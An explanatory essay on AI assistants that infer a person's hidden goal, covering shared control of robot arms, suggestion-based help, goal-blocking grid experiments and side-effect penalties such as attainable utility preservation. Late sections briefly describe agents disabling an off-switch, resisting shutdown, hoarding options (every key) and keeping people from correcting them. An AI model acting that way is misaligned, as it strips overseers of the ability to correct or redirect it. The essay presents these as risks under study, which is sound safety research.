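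**The assistant's planning has to be correct.** Fern and colleagues proved that choosing the best help for a hidden goal is in general PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient exact method for such problems. Practical assistants therefore use shortcuts. A common one is QMDP, in which the assistant plans as though it will know the person's goal for certain after the next step. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* calls this an optimistic approximation that is rarely exact for typical problems with hidden information, but shows that it is exact in some assistance games, where the person's first action can identify the goal.

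The shortcut can make harmful help look attractive even when the robot's beliefs about the person's goal are correct. Suppose a person is about to force a door open for a result worth 0.6. The robot can let them, or lead them down a corridor to two locked doors that only it can open. One door is worth 1 to the person and the other 0. The robot correctly believes that each is equally likely to be the one they want, and nothing in the corridor will reveal which. A robot using the shortcut assumes it will know the goal by the time it reaches the doors, so it values the corridor at 1. But it will still have to guess, so the corridor is worth only 0.5 on average, and the person would have done better without help.

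### Who loses when the average rises

Even if all these conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the average over the goals people might have. People whose goal the robot guesses wrongly can still lose everything they would have achieved alone, as in the earlier example where opening one door locked the rest. In that case the robot has harmed them, although it had no better strategy given what it knew.

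Help that improves the average result can also leave some people predictably worse off. Imagine that half the people the robot helps are experts who would get 0.9 alone and half are beginners who would get 0.3. If the robot cannot tell them apart, it can only use the average, 0.6, as its estimate of what each person would get alone. If right help is again worth 1 and wrong help 0, acting at 70 per cent confidence gives each person 0.7 on average. The beginners gain 0.4, but the experts lose an average of 0.2 each time the robot acts this way, for as long as they use it.

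A designer could protect everyone by allowing only help that leaves nobody worse off, whichever goal on the list they have. With the original values, the robot could then never open a door while it had any doubt, and people whose goal it would have guessed correctly would lose the benefit. The side passage worth 0.7 would still be allowed, because it beats the 0.6 from no help under all three goals, although it would fail the test for the experts. Whether the stricter rule is worth losing that benefit depends on how bad the losses from wrong guesses are and whether the person can refuse the help.

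### When the goal is right and the help still hurts

Help can leave a person worse off even when the assistant knows their goal perfectly. In *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Dieckow and Murena (2026) give an example in which the assistant can only make suggestions. At a first fork, going left ends the task with a reward of 0.5, and going right leads to a second fork. There, going right gives a reward of 1 and going left gives −1. Without help, an inexperienced person goes left at the first fork and gets 0.5. If they reached the second fork, they would choose at random.

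The assistant knows all the rewards and suggests going right both times, which is the best route for anyone who takes it to the end. The person follows each suggestion with probability α and otherwise does what they would have done alone. With probability 1 − α they ignore the first suggestion and get 0.5. With probability α they go right. At the second fork they either follow the suggestion, again with probability α, and get 1, or choose at random and get 0 on average. Their expected reward is therefore

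(1 − α) × 0.5 + α × α = (1 − α)/2 + α².

This differs from 0.5 by α(α − ½), which is negative whenever α is between 0 and ½. Someone who follows a quarter of the suggestions does worst, at about 0.44. People who ignore the assistant lose nothing, and people who follow more than half of its suggestions gain. Those in between lose because they follow it often enough to get into a situation they cannot handle, but too rarely to get out.

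The assistant in this example is right about the goal but wrongly plans as though the person will follow every suggestion. An assistant that knew α was below ½ would suggest going left at the first fork, or say nothing. Dieckow and Murena state a general result, without giving the proof in their short paper, that if an assistant knows how a person acts alone and how often they accept suggestions, its best suggestions never leave them worse off on average. Suggesting what the person would have done anyway has the same effect as saying nothing.

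The loss in the example is at most 0.0625, but Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) proved in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* that there is no limit on how large it can be. For any acceptance rate strictly between 0 and 1, and any size of loss, they can construct a task in which advice that would be best for a perfectly obedient person leaves a less obedient one worse off by that amount. In one of their examples, the advice leads to a state where the person, left to their own habits, makes a serious mistake. They suggest that this state could represent a new treatment that a doctor isn't used to prescribing. If rewards count half as much with each step into the future, following all the advice raises the total from 0.5 to 0.55, but following half of it cuts the total to about 0.28. The advice does harm at any acceptance rate below 95 per cent.

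These losses occur only when decisions affect later ones. If doctors treat patients who arrive independently, for example, and each decision has its full benefit immediately, following good advice half the time gives half the benefit. The harm arises when people mix two plans that each work only if carried through.

People often accept only some of a tool's recommendations. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode about 71 per cent of them, which puts their acceptance rate in the range where advice hurts in the fork example. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent. This figure measures the cost of ignoring the tool, but does not show whether the merchants would have done better without it.

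A constant α may also describe people poorly. *More Than Irrational* (2025) instead models a person who accepts a suggestion when they are very unsure what to do and otherwise keeps to their own plan. This model would predict no harm at the two forks. At the first fork, the person is certain about going left, so they would ignore the advice and get their usual 0.5. If they did reach the second fork, they would be unsure and would accept the suggestion that saves them. But someone with the opposite habit, who follows the first suggestion out of curiosity and then trusts their own judgement, gets 0 on average.

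An assistant can estimate how a person responds to suggestions by watching which ones they follow, just as it estimates their goal. Dieckow and Murena built an assistant that does this and tested it on a grid where a simulated person had to reach a target but was drawn to some landmarks and repelled by others. In a layout with strongly repellent areas, when the person accepted at most 30 per cent of suggestions, the assistant clearly outperformed one that always suggested the best route. It did about as well as an assistant that knew the person's habits from the start. In a separate test of wrong estimates, performance suffered most when the assistant greatly overestimated how often the person would accept. When acceptance fell over time and the assistant could choose to suggest nothing, it saved its suggestions for the moments that mattered most. Dieckow and Murena have not yet tested it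 with real people, whose willingness to listen may depend on how good the earlier advice was.

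## Sharing the controls with an assistant that may be wrong

In shared control, a person and an assistant steer one device together, such as a robot arm. The device receives a single command that already includes the assistant's input, so the person can't reject that input as they could a suggestion. If the assistant has guessed the wrong goal, the person has to overpower it or change its guess while still trying to steer.

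### Blending two commands

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, describe many kinds of shared control with one formula:

executed command = (1 − α) × person's command + α × assistant's command.

The assistant predicts where the person wants to go, works out how it would move there, and contributes that movement. The weight α runs from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the assistant does. Dragan and Srinivasa propose that α should rise with the assistant's confidence in its prediction. This replaces the yes-or-no threshold of the previous section with a sliding scale. Older designs fit the same formula, such as an arm that takes over for the final grasp by switching α from 0 to 1 when it gets near the object.

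When the prediction is right, blending reduces steering errors. Suppose a person aims 10 centimetres to one side of a cup and the assistant aims at the cup. With α at 0.5, the arm ends up 5 centimetres off, so the person can be twice as inaccurate as they could be without help and still grasp the cup.

Now suppose the person wants a bottle on the right and pushes towards it at speed 1, while the assistant predicts that they want a cup on the left and steers left at the same speed. The arm's speed to the right is (1 − α) − α, or 1 − 2α. At α = 0.2 it moves right at 0.6, and at α = 0.5 it stops. At α = 0.8 it moves left at 0.6, although the person is pushing right as hard as before. A designer could keep the arm moving right in this case by capping α below one half, but the cap would also limit how much the assistant can correct when it is right.

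A lot then depends on how the assistant measures its confidence. In their experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa used

c = max(0, 1 − d/D),

where d is the distance to the predicted object and D is a distance beyond which confidence is zero. If D is 40 centimetres and the cup is 8 centimetres away, confidence is 0.8. This measures how close the cup is and ignores how well the person's movements fit it. Someone reaching past the cup for a bottle behind it would make the assistant more confident in the cup.

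Dragan and Srinivasa also proved that blending cannot trap the arm at one spot whatever the person does, unless the assistant is in effect adversarial. When the two commands cancel at α = 0.5, the person can move the arm by pushing upwards instead. But the arm can still be out of the person's control, because at α = 1 it keeps moving towards the cup until the assistant changes its prediction.

### The price of a confident mistake

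Earlier studies had produced conflicting results about whether people like a robot to take over. Dragan and Srinivasa suspected that the answer depends on whether the robot is right and how hard the task is, so they varied both, along with how assertive the assistance was.

Eight students controlled a robot arm by moving their bodies in front of a tracking system. Each trial had two objects on a table, and the student had to grasp the farther one. In half the tasks, the experimenters gave the robot the correct target. In the other half, the robot predicted that the target was whichever object was closest to the student's input, so it was wrong until the student had clearly moved towards the farther one. On easy tasks the target was within comfortable reach, and on hard tasks it was at the limit of what the interface allowed.

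Every student did every type of task with both timid and aggressive assistance. Timid assistance increased α as confidence rose, but levelled off before taking full control. Aggressive assistance took over as soon as confidence passed a threshold.

An average task took about 28 seconds. Tasks took 30.1 seconds longer when the robot was wrong than when it was right, and hard tasks took 22.9 seconds longer than easy ones. Tasks took 19.4 seconds longer overall with aggressive assistance than with timid assistance, but the difference depended heavily on whether the robot was right. Timid assistance was clearly faster when the robot was wrong. When the robot was right, the two were about equal on easy tasks, and aggressive assistance was faster for every student on hard tasks.

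The overall average is also based on a robot that is wrong half the time. Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that aggressive assistance would be more efficient than timid assistance if the robot were wrong in less than 16 per cent of cases. That break-even point implies that a wrong takeover lost about five times as much time as a right one saved. Combined with the 19.4-second gap, it gives roughly 48 seconds lost and 9 seconds saved. An assistant that is wrong in 20 per cent of cases would therefore still do better to be timid.

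The students mostly preferred the version they were faster with, though some preferences were stronger than the difference in times would suggest. When the task was easy and the robot predicted correctly, opinions split, and some students chose the timid version although they were slightly slower with it, because they felt more in control. Others followed the aggressive robot's movements without realising they were no longer steering. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), their journal article on the same approach, Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that the balance of control should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and even on the particular user.

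The system was designed so that people could correct these mistakes. When the arm set off towards the wrong object, people quickly pushed against it, which lowered its confidence and gave them back control. The 48 seconds are roughly the time this correction took, and a mistake that nobody could undo would do more harm. Strong assistance also made prediction harder, because people steered less precisely when the robot was doing most of the work.

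Dragan and Srinivasa report a comparison between two kinds of help, so the experiment does not show that a wrong assistant is worse than none. The students drove the arm unaided during training, but the researchers used those times only to adjust for differences in skill.

### Steering towards several goals at once

An assistant that blends in this way backs a single goal, so while it is unsure it can do little. On a crowded table it may be unsure until the hand has almost arrived. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, had the robot act on its whole belief instead. For each possible movement a, it calculates

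Q(b, a, u) = Σ b(g) Q_g(x, a, u),

where x is the arm's position, u is the person's current command, b(g) is the probability of goal g, and Q_g is the cost of making that movement and then doing the best thing for g. The robot favours movements with a low total, which includes a penalty for departing from the person's command.

Hindsight optimisation is another name for QMDP, the shortcut that led the robot to choose badly in the corridor with two locked doors, where nothing would reveal the goal in time. Javdani and colleagues argue that it suits shared control better, because a person using the joystick keeps providing evidence about their goal without the robot having to seek it.

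Suppose the hand is directly between a cup on the left and a bottle on the right, and each goal pulls the hand with a strength equal to its probability. If both are equally likely, the pulls cancel and the robot adds nothing. If the cup has a probability of 0.7 and the bottle 0.3, the robot adds a pull of 0.4 to the left.

If both objects are instead 3 units ahead of the hand and 1 unit to either side, each pull is mostly forwards. With equal probabilities, the sideways parts cancel and a forward pull of about 0.95 remains, so the robot can help at full strength without knowing which object the person wants. If it wrongly favours the cup at 0.7 to 0.3, the sideways pull is only about 0.13. This protection exists because the robot is uncertain or the goals lie in a similar direction, and it disappears when neither is true. If the hand is back between the two objects and the robot gives the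 cup a probability of 0.97, it pulls left at 0.94, much as a confident blending assistant would.

Javdani and colleagues compared hindsight optimisation with blending in a study of ten people with robotics experience. Each person used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with each system. Both systems used the same prediction method. With hindsight optimisation, people finished significantly faster and gave significantly less input.

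On a seven-point scale, participants rated their willingness to use hindsight optimisation at 4.1 on average, against 4.9 for blending. When asked to choose between the two on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimisation), they averaged 2.9. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both were the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Participants also reported feeling more in control with blending. One found that they got faster with practice but still disliked the sense that the system had a mind of its own, and another complained of unexpected movements.

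Recordings of the joystick commands suggest why opinions differed. Some of those who preferred hindsight optimisation had changed how they steered, leaving most of the movement to the robot and giving only enough input to point it at the right object. One person never used one of the three directions of movement. People who preferred blending often pushed against the robot. In the example Javdani and colleagues show, the person would sometimes have pushed against it even if it had known the goal for certain, so the disagreement was partly about the route. That person was still faster with the assistance they disliked.

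Their model assumes that people steer as though no assistant were present, but those who let the robot do the work clearly did not. The study also had no unaided trials with the objects, because people drove the arm without help only in training, with an empty table. It shows that acting on the whole belief can save time compared with backing one goal, though people felt somewhat less in control. It did not compare either method with no help.

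### A copilot in a landing game

The experiments by Du and colleagues do include a comparison with unaided play, in a simulated moon lander. The player has to land between two flags, using a main thruster and two side thrusters. Each command is one of six thruster combinations, which a copilot cannot average as it would two joystick movements. It replaces the player's command only when that command looks worse than the best alternative by more than a set margin, and otherwise passes it through.

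The copilot earned rewards for landing at the right place but could not see the flags, so it had, in effect, to work out the landing site from the player's last 20 commands. Du and colleagues trained one version on this reward alone and another on the reward plus a bonus for keeping the craft controllable.

They first tested both versions with simulated pilots, each a flawed copy of a program that could see the flags. The unflawed program landed successfully 58.2 per cent of the time. The table gives the flawed pilots' percentage of successful landings, averaged over ten runs of 100 attempts. Each assisted figure is for the copilot that worked best with that pilot.

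| Simulated pilot | Alone | Ordinary copilot | Empowerment copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Laggy: repeats its last action with probability 0.85 | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Noisy: takes a wrong action with probability 0.3 | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Steers sideways but never fires the main thruster | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

Only the noisy pilot did worse with help than alone. It landed 11.6 per cent of the time alone and 8.5 per cent with the ordinary copilot, even though that copilot was the best of those available. The drop is small, and Du and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between runs. The same kind of copilot more than tripled the laggy pilot's success rate.

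One possible explanation is that the noisy pilot's commands are misleading evidence about where it wants to land, because it may thrust in the wrong direction, whereas the laggy pilot's commands were right but arrive late. The pilot that does nothing offers a rough check, because a copilot can learn nothing about the landing site from it. The ordinary copilot landed 5.9 per cent of the time with that pilot and only 8.5 per cent with the noisy one, so the noisy pilot's commands seem to have helped it little. But nobody measured which landing site the copilot had inferred, and it may simply have flown badly after only 500 training games.

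The empowerment copilot raised the noisy pilot's success rate to 30.7 per cent. With the laggy pilot, it did about as well as the ordinary copilot. The comparison somewhat favours the empowerment copilot, because Du and colleagues tried bonus weights from 0.00001 to 10 and kept the one that worked best.

They then tested both copilots with 20 people. Each participant practised for 25 games and then played 50 with each copilot, in an order that varied between participants. Both copilots had already trained with the laggy pilot and kept learning during play. People landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with the empowerment copilot, a highly significant difference.

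Participants also rated parts of the task as significantly easier with the empowerment copilot. They felt somewhat more in control with it (4.7 against 3.6 out of 7), but that difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions. Judging by their comments, the copilot steadied the craft but reduced their control over the side thrusters, which most people could manage. The ordinary copilot sometimes took over and flew away from the target. In one recorded flight, it swung the lander left while the player was trying to go right.

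The 17 per cent does not show that the ordinary copilot did harm, because Du and colleagues report no success rate for people playing alone, and the practice games do not provide one. The ordinary copilot may have made participants do worse if they were like the noisy pilot, or it may have helped them a great deal, though less than the other copilot did, if they were like the laggy one.

### Recent comparisons with unaided control

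Several studies from 2026 do include people steering without help, and the average results often favour assistance. *Assistron* (2026) shares control between a person and a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. People rated it quicker and easier to use than a plain joystick, and it took significantly less mental and physical effort. But they trusted it less and gave it lower ratings for doing what they wanted. Javdani and colleagues found a similar trade-off, but here the comparison is with no assistance at all. Even so, people were more willing to use *Assistron* again than the joystick.

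Averages can also hide a split between users. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026), one group of participants preferred no assistance and another preferred assistance combined with a safety layer that takes account of obstacles. Reactions to assistance without that layer were mixed, and people reported less control when the help departed from what they intended. Assistance without the safety layer also tended to increase collisions in cluttered spaces. Collisions were fewest when people had the safety layer but steered for themselves, with no assistant pulling towards a predicted goal.

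*Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) tested a mobile robot that people control at home through electrical signals from their muscles. By the last day, shared control was faster than unaided control, with a similar workload, and times varied less from trial to trial. It helped most when the robot had to cross several rooms or line up with distant objects. When the user could see the task up close, unaided control was sometimes just as fast. In one trial, a misdetection contributed to shared control taking 1.25 minutes longer than unaided control. The error seems to have been in the robot's perception rather than in its guess about the person's goal, but either kind of error can leave the person to undo movements they didn't ask for.

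People can correct a wrong prediction sooner if they can tell what the prediction is. Participants in the 2012 study said that assistance is good when it is clear that the robot is doing the right thing. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, used the arm's resistance to show people the prediction. While confidence is below a threshold, the arm moves most easily towards the goal it has inferred and resists movement away from it. Just below the threshold, the resistance is about twice the base level directly away from the goal and almost zero towards it. Above the threshold, the arm actively guides the person towards the goal.

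This design improved performance and agreement between person and robot in grasping tasks with two interfaces, compared with both unaided control and standard shared control. Someone who feels resistance learns early that the robot has misread their goal. Above the threshold, however, when the robot is confident but wrong, the person discovers the mistake by being pulled towards the wrong object.

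All these systems still need the true goal to be among the ones they consider. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) let the list of goals change during the task. A language model reads a description of the scene and proposes likely goals. After the person opens an oven, for example, it might add "put food in the oven". The person's steering then raises or lowers the probability of each goal. If the steering matches none of them, the robot returns full control to the person, which is what the robot at the four doors should have done when the person walked past B.

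In a study with 12 people doing tabletop tasks, the system reduced the time they spent steering and improved their satisfaction compared with other shared-control methods. Less time steering does not guarantee a better result, and Fu and colleagues found that people still had to correct fine errors in the movements that the language model had programmed. Setting α to zero lets the person steer again, but only from the arm's current position, and it does not undo what the arm has already done, such as knocking over a glass.

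## How a wrong commitment closes off the true goal

Getting the controls back helps a person only if they can still reach their goal. An assistant can make that goal unreachable without touching the person's controls, by rearranging the space they both work in. In a simulation by Du and colleagues, separate from their landing game, an assistant that has misjudged the goal sometimes puts a heavy block on top of the person's true goal.

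### The block on the goal

The simulation takes place on a grid of squares. A simulated person tries to reach one of the squares and always heads straight for it. Some squares hold blocks, which the person can't move. The assistant can move a block to any free square next to it. It sees the person and the blocks but doesn't know which square is the goal.

The main results cover two layouts. In one, the person starts in a corner behind two blocks, and in the other, they start in the centre with a block on each of the four sides. In both, the person can't go anywhere until the assistant moves a block to another position.

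If an assistant that uses goal inference is wrong or unsure about the goal, it may move a block onto the true goal, because it treats a square with little or no probability of being the goal as a harmless place to leave a block. The person walks up to the block and waits beside it. Since the person has no useful move left, the assistant gets no new evidence and leaves the block there. After 1,000 steps, the trial counts as a failure.

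Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with randomly placed goals and varied the assistant's list of candidate goals. They also tested an assistant that ignored goals and tried to increase the person's empowerment, and one that knew the goal from the start. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the person reached the goal, with the average number of steps in brackets.

| Assistant | Person in corner | Person in centre |
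|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100 (4.35) | 100 (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92 (4.51) | 55 (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90 (4.35) | 50 (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100 (5.24) | 100 (4.8) |
| Knows the goal | 100 (4.1) | 100 (1.91) |

With a short list of possible goals that included the true one, the goal-inference assistant always succeeded and was faster than the empowerment assistant, by about one step in the corner and two in the centre. Leaving out the true goal cut its success rate in the centre to 55 per cent. It did no better with a list of every square, which necessarily included the true goal. An assistant can therefore block the true goal while still considering it possible. Mistakes were much more common in the centre than in the corner, perhaps because the assistant had four blocks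 to misplace instead of two.

The step counts leave out failed trials, which makes the assistants that failed most look faster than they were. In the centre, the assistant with the longest list succeeded in only half of its trials, but its average of 2.27 steps makes it look like the fastest form of goal inference. If each failure counted as 1,000 steps, its average would be about 501.

Some of these failures may come from the particular goal-inference program. A reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues asked exactly how the assistant updated its belief about the goal, which the paper's main description does not explain. An assistant that weighed all the possible goals would try to leave blocks on the squares least likely to be the goal, and it is unclear how far this one did so. Another reviewer pointed out that in both of the paper's test environments, the chance of reaching the goal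 rises directly with the number of places the person can reach. That favours an assistant designed to keep places reachable.

### The missing comparison with no help

The results include no trials without an assistant. The person starts behind blocks they can't move, so they would apparently never get out alone. If so, even the assistant that failed half the time was better than no assistant, because it helped the other half of the people reach their goal and left the rest no worse off than if they had stayed trapped. The experiment therefore shows that goal inference can do much worse than another form of help, but not that it can do worse than no help.

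The same mistake would do harm if the person could have reached the goal alone. Suppose one side of the centre square is open and the goal is three steps away. The assistant thinks the person wants a different square, so it moves a block to clear the way there and puts that block on the true goal. The person then never reaches the goal. This cannot happen in either layout in the table.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) tested the grid again with two, five, seven and ten blocks, and added an assistant that acts at random. Goal inference and Du and colleagues' empowerment method both failed on all but the easiest version. On the harder versions, the empowerment method earned less than the random assistant. This comparison doesn't show how people would have done alone, because a random assistant sometimes frees them.

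### Which mistakes can be undone

The assistant could lift the block off the goal in one move, and the mistake lasts only because the assistant has no reason to correct it. Du and colleagues note that switching to the empowerment method would solve the problem, because moving the block gives the person somewhere to go.

Other mistakes can't be undone, whatever the assistant learns later. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a robotic factory assistant whose designers have described its goal incorrectly. If the robot goes to the wrong place, the designers can correct the goal and send it somewhere else, but correcting the goal doesn't repair the damage if the robot has broken expensive equipment or injured a worker. Many mistakes can be only partly undone. A robot that spills paint on the factory floor can clean it up, but the cleaning takes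 time and the paint is lost.

Whether a mistake counts as reversible also depends on who has to reverse it, how quickly and at what cost. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) includes these conditions in its definition of a side effect, which is meant for pricing the risks of software agents' actions. An action has a side effect if it changes some specified part of the outside world, compared with doing nothing, and the agent can't reverse the change freely and immediately by itself within set limits on time and cost. Examples include payments, emails and database entries. A mistaken payment can count even if the shop may refund it, because the agent can't make the shop do so.

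Under a definition like this, the block on the goal would not count as a side effect, because the assistant can remove it immediately without help. But the person can't move blocks, so it stays on the goal unless the assistant removes it.

An assistant that can undo its actions won't necessarily do so. Yang and colleagues simulated an assistant that moves boxes on a grid to help one person while a bystander pursues their own goal. When the assistant used goal inference and could only push boxes, the bystander had less influence than with a randomly acting assistant in 49 of 100 layouts. When it could also pull boxes, and so reverse its pushes, this happened in 61 layouts. The difference was not statistically significant, but the results give no sign that the ability to undo pushes protected the bystander.

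### What it is worth to wait

If a mistake would be final, an assistant may do better to wait, even when it thinks one goal is more likely. Suppose a robot gives goal A a probability of 0.6 and goal B a probability of 0.4. The right help is worth 1 to the person and the wrong help 0, and serving one goal rules out the other. Committing to A now gives the person an average value of 0.6.

Now suppose that waiting costs a tenth of the value. If the robot learns the goal in time, it earns 0.9. If it learns nothing, it has to guess A after all and earns 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. Let q be the probability that it learns the goal in time. Waiting then earns

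0.9q + 0.54(1 − q) = 0.54 + 0.36q,

which is more than 0.6 when q is greater than one sixth. If the robot has an even chance of learning the goal, waiting earns 0.72. Keeping both goals reachable is then worth 0.12 more than committing, even after paying for the delay. This gain is the option value of waiting.

The calculation changes if the robot can undo a wrong choice. Suppose it commits to A, learns that the person wanted B, and switches to B for a result worth r. Committing now is then worth 0.6 + 0.4qr. If r is 0.5, waiting is better only when q is above 3/8. If r is 0.75 or more, waiting is never better, and the robot should start on its best guess and correct it later.

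This assumes that the robot is as likely to learn the goal after acting as it would be by waiting. That was not true on the grid, because a person standing beside a blocked goal reveals nothing new. If committing cuts off all further evidence, the robot never learns that it should switch, so committing earns 0.6 no matter how small the penalty for switching is. Waiting is then better whenever q is above one sixth, as if the mistake were irreversible.

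The robot's probabilities also have to reflect its uncertainty. Waiting yields at most 0.9 here, so a robot that is more than 90 per cent sure of a goal will always commit to it. The robot that wrongly gave door B a probability of 0.97 would therefore not wait, even if it would have seen the person walk past B a few steps later.

### Preparing for a goal that nobody has revealed yet

Most tasks involve a long series of decisions, and the assistant can do useful things while it waits. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) describe an assistance game in which the assistant doesn't know the payoff until the person reveals it at a random later time. They compare the assistant to an Uber driver without a customer, who drives to a spot within quick reach of many likely customers.

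Their main theorem divides the value of the assistant's behaviour into two parts. Let t be the step at which the person reveals the payoff, and let R̄(s) be the reward for being in state s, averaged over all the payoffs the person might have. The assistant's expected score is

(1 − γ) E[ Σᵢ γⁱ R̄(sᵢ) ] + E[ γᵗ⁺¹ POWER(sₜ) ],

where the sum runs from step 0 to step t. The first part is what the assistant earns on average before it knows the payoff. The second part depends on the state it has reached when it finds out. To calculate POWER for a state, take each possible payoff, work out the best the assistant could do from the next step onwards if it knew that payoff, and average the results. (The calculation also rescales them so that they don't grow with the length of the future.) The best behaviour before the goal is known therefore balances average reward against the ability to serve many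 goals later.

How much each part matters depends on when the assistant expects to learn the payoff. If that time is extremely far off, the assistant can't do better than maximise the average reward. If every state has the same average reward, only the ability to serve later goals matters.

The theorem takes a simpler form when the person has the same probability p of revealing the payoff at every step. The assistant can then give each state the score

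R′(s) = (1 − p) R̄(s) + p V(s),

where V(s) is the best total reward available from s, averaged over the possible payoffs. It plans to maximise these scores, discounting each future step by (1 − p)γ. Unlike most planning with a hidden goal, this is an ordinary problem that a computer can solve efficiently.

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor between rooms A and B, and the person wants it in A with probability 0.6 and in B with probability 0.4. Each step in the right room earns 1, every other step earns 0, and the doors lock behind the robot. Let γ be 0.9. If the robot is still in the corridor when it learns the payoff, it can earn 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, whichever room is right. If it is in room A, it earns 10 if A is right and 0 if B is right, or 6 on average. The corridor's score is therefore 9p, and room A's is 0.6(1 − p) + 6p. The corridor scores higher when p is greater than one sixth,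 the same threshold as in the waiting example, because a one-step delay again loses a tenth of the value.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, both players can see the current one, and the reward depends only on that state.
- The person's actions don't change the world.
- The person reveals the whole payoff in one step, accurately, and at a time that doesn't depend on anything the assistant has done.
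- The assistant learns nothing about the payoff before then, but it starts with the correct probabilities for the possible payoffs.

Turner and colleagues accept that this model of the person is simplistic and that the probabilities are hard to specify in practice. The assumption about timing matters most for the blocked goal. In their game, the assistant is sure to learn what the person wants whatever it does in the meantime, but on the grid, putting the block on the goal stops the assistant from getting more evidence of what that is.

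### Penalising side effects

Designers can also try to keep options open without estimating the probability of every goal. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes a machine that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room, because nobody thought to forbid it. A designer can penalise actions that change what the assistant could achieve afterwards, instead of listing every such accident.

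*Conservative Agency* proposed a penalty of this kind, called attainable utility preservation. For an action a in state s, the assistant receives

R(s, a) − λ Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

R is the reward the assistant's designers specified, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets how strongly the penalty counts. The designers also choose a set of extra goals, and Qᵢ is the most the assistant could still achieve on the i-th of these after the action in brackets. The extra goals don't have to resemble the true one. Five randomly generated goals were enough in tests by Turner and colleagues, because an action that spoils many goals at once, such as breaking a machine, is likely to spoil the true one too.

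The penalty needs a baseline, just as a measure of harm does. If the assistant compares the present with how things were at the start, it is penalised even for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. If it compares the present with a world in which it had never acted, it might undo its own work. For example, an assistant rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt might save it, collect the reward and then put it back to restore what would have happened without it. The formula avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. But once the assistant has made a mistake, it incurs no penalty for doing nothing, so this baseline gives it no reason to repair the damage.

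The formula also penalises gains in what the assistant could achieve, whereas an earlier method, relative reachability, penalised only losses. Turner and colleagues include gains because an assistant that prevents its own shutdown becomes better able to pursue almost any goal and harder to correct.

A comparison made one step at a time can miss slow effects. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can disable its off-switch shortly before a shutdown. Comparing the immediate outcomes gives a penalty of 1, while comparing the eventual outcomes would give 250 at the discount rate used in the experiments. One suggested fix is to simulate several steps ahead, which requires an accurate model of the environment.

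Designers also have to choose the weight λ. If it is too low, side effects return, but in the 2019 tests a value above 1 stopped the agent from ever finishing its task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead adjusts λ while the agent runs, and gives formal guarantees on how often the agent violates its limits.

In their 2022 paper, Turner and colleagues tested whether the penalty does what their theorem prescribes. They used two small grids in which an agent had to reach a target square. In one, the quickest route pushed a crate into a corner, and the agent could never get it out. In the other, the agent could bump into a person pacing back and forth. They compared an agent that used the penalty with one trained only to reach the target. After ten steps, they revealed a goal neither agent had seen and scored each agent on what it had earned so far plus the most it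 could still earn.

In the crate grid, the agent with the penalty scored higher for 78 per cent of 1,000 random goals, and its average lead across all 1,000 was 15.6 points. In the grid with the pacing person, it scored higher for only 49 per cent, and the median difference was almost exactly zero. Turner and colleagues say they don't know why the two grids differed.

Turner and colleagues also tried a goal that rewarded reaching the target but punished the side effect. The agent with the penalty scored 472 points more than the other agent in the crate grid and 495 more in the other grid. When they reversed the goal so that it rewarded the side effect, the agent with the penalty scored only 2 and 20 points less. At their discount rate, earning 1 point at every step for ever is worth 250 points. The penalty therefore avoided a large loss under the original goal and gave up little under the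 reversed one. But they tested it in only two tiny worlds, and they have not proved that acting under the penalty is the best behaviour in the game their theorem describes.

A penalty can also target particular actions. *RLVP* (2026) penalised destructive actions that a program could detect, and rewarded the agent for acting safely in the same situations. Across five training runs, the agent took about a sixth as many destructive actions as one trained only on outcomes. It also issued more productive commands, so it had not become safer just by doing less. This approach works only when designers can recognise an action as bad without knowing what the person wants. They can't do that for moving a block from one square to another, because the move does harm only when the person needs to be in the second square.

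### The assistant's options and the person's options

POWER and attainable utility preservation both measure what the assistant could do. When the assistant puts a block on the person's goal, its own options hardly change, because it can still clear the way to any square on the grid, with one extra move for the blocked square. A penalty based on the assistant's abilities would therefore be small, even though the person has lost the only square they wanted.

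An assistant can increase its own options by taking away the person's. Suppose a robot collects every key in a building. It can now open any door as soon as it learns where the person wants to go, so it is well prepared by the theorem's standard, but the person can no longer open any door without it. This does no harm in the theorem's game, because the person never acts on the world directly and is certain to reveal what they want. But if a person can't make themselves understood, or the robot misreads their goal, they would have been better off keeping the keys.

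Turner and colleagues similarly warn that an assistant that shares its surroundings with people may prevent them from correcting it so that it can keep pursuing its current objective. It may also travel too far away for them to reach easily. In either case, people lose the ability to redirect the assistant, and that ability is what made its preparations useful.

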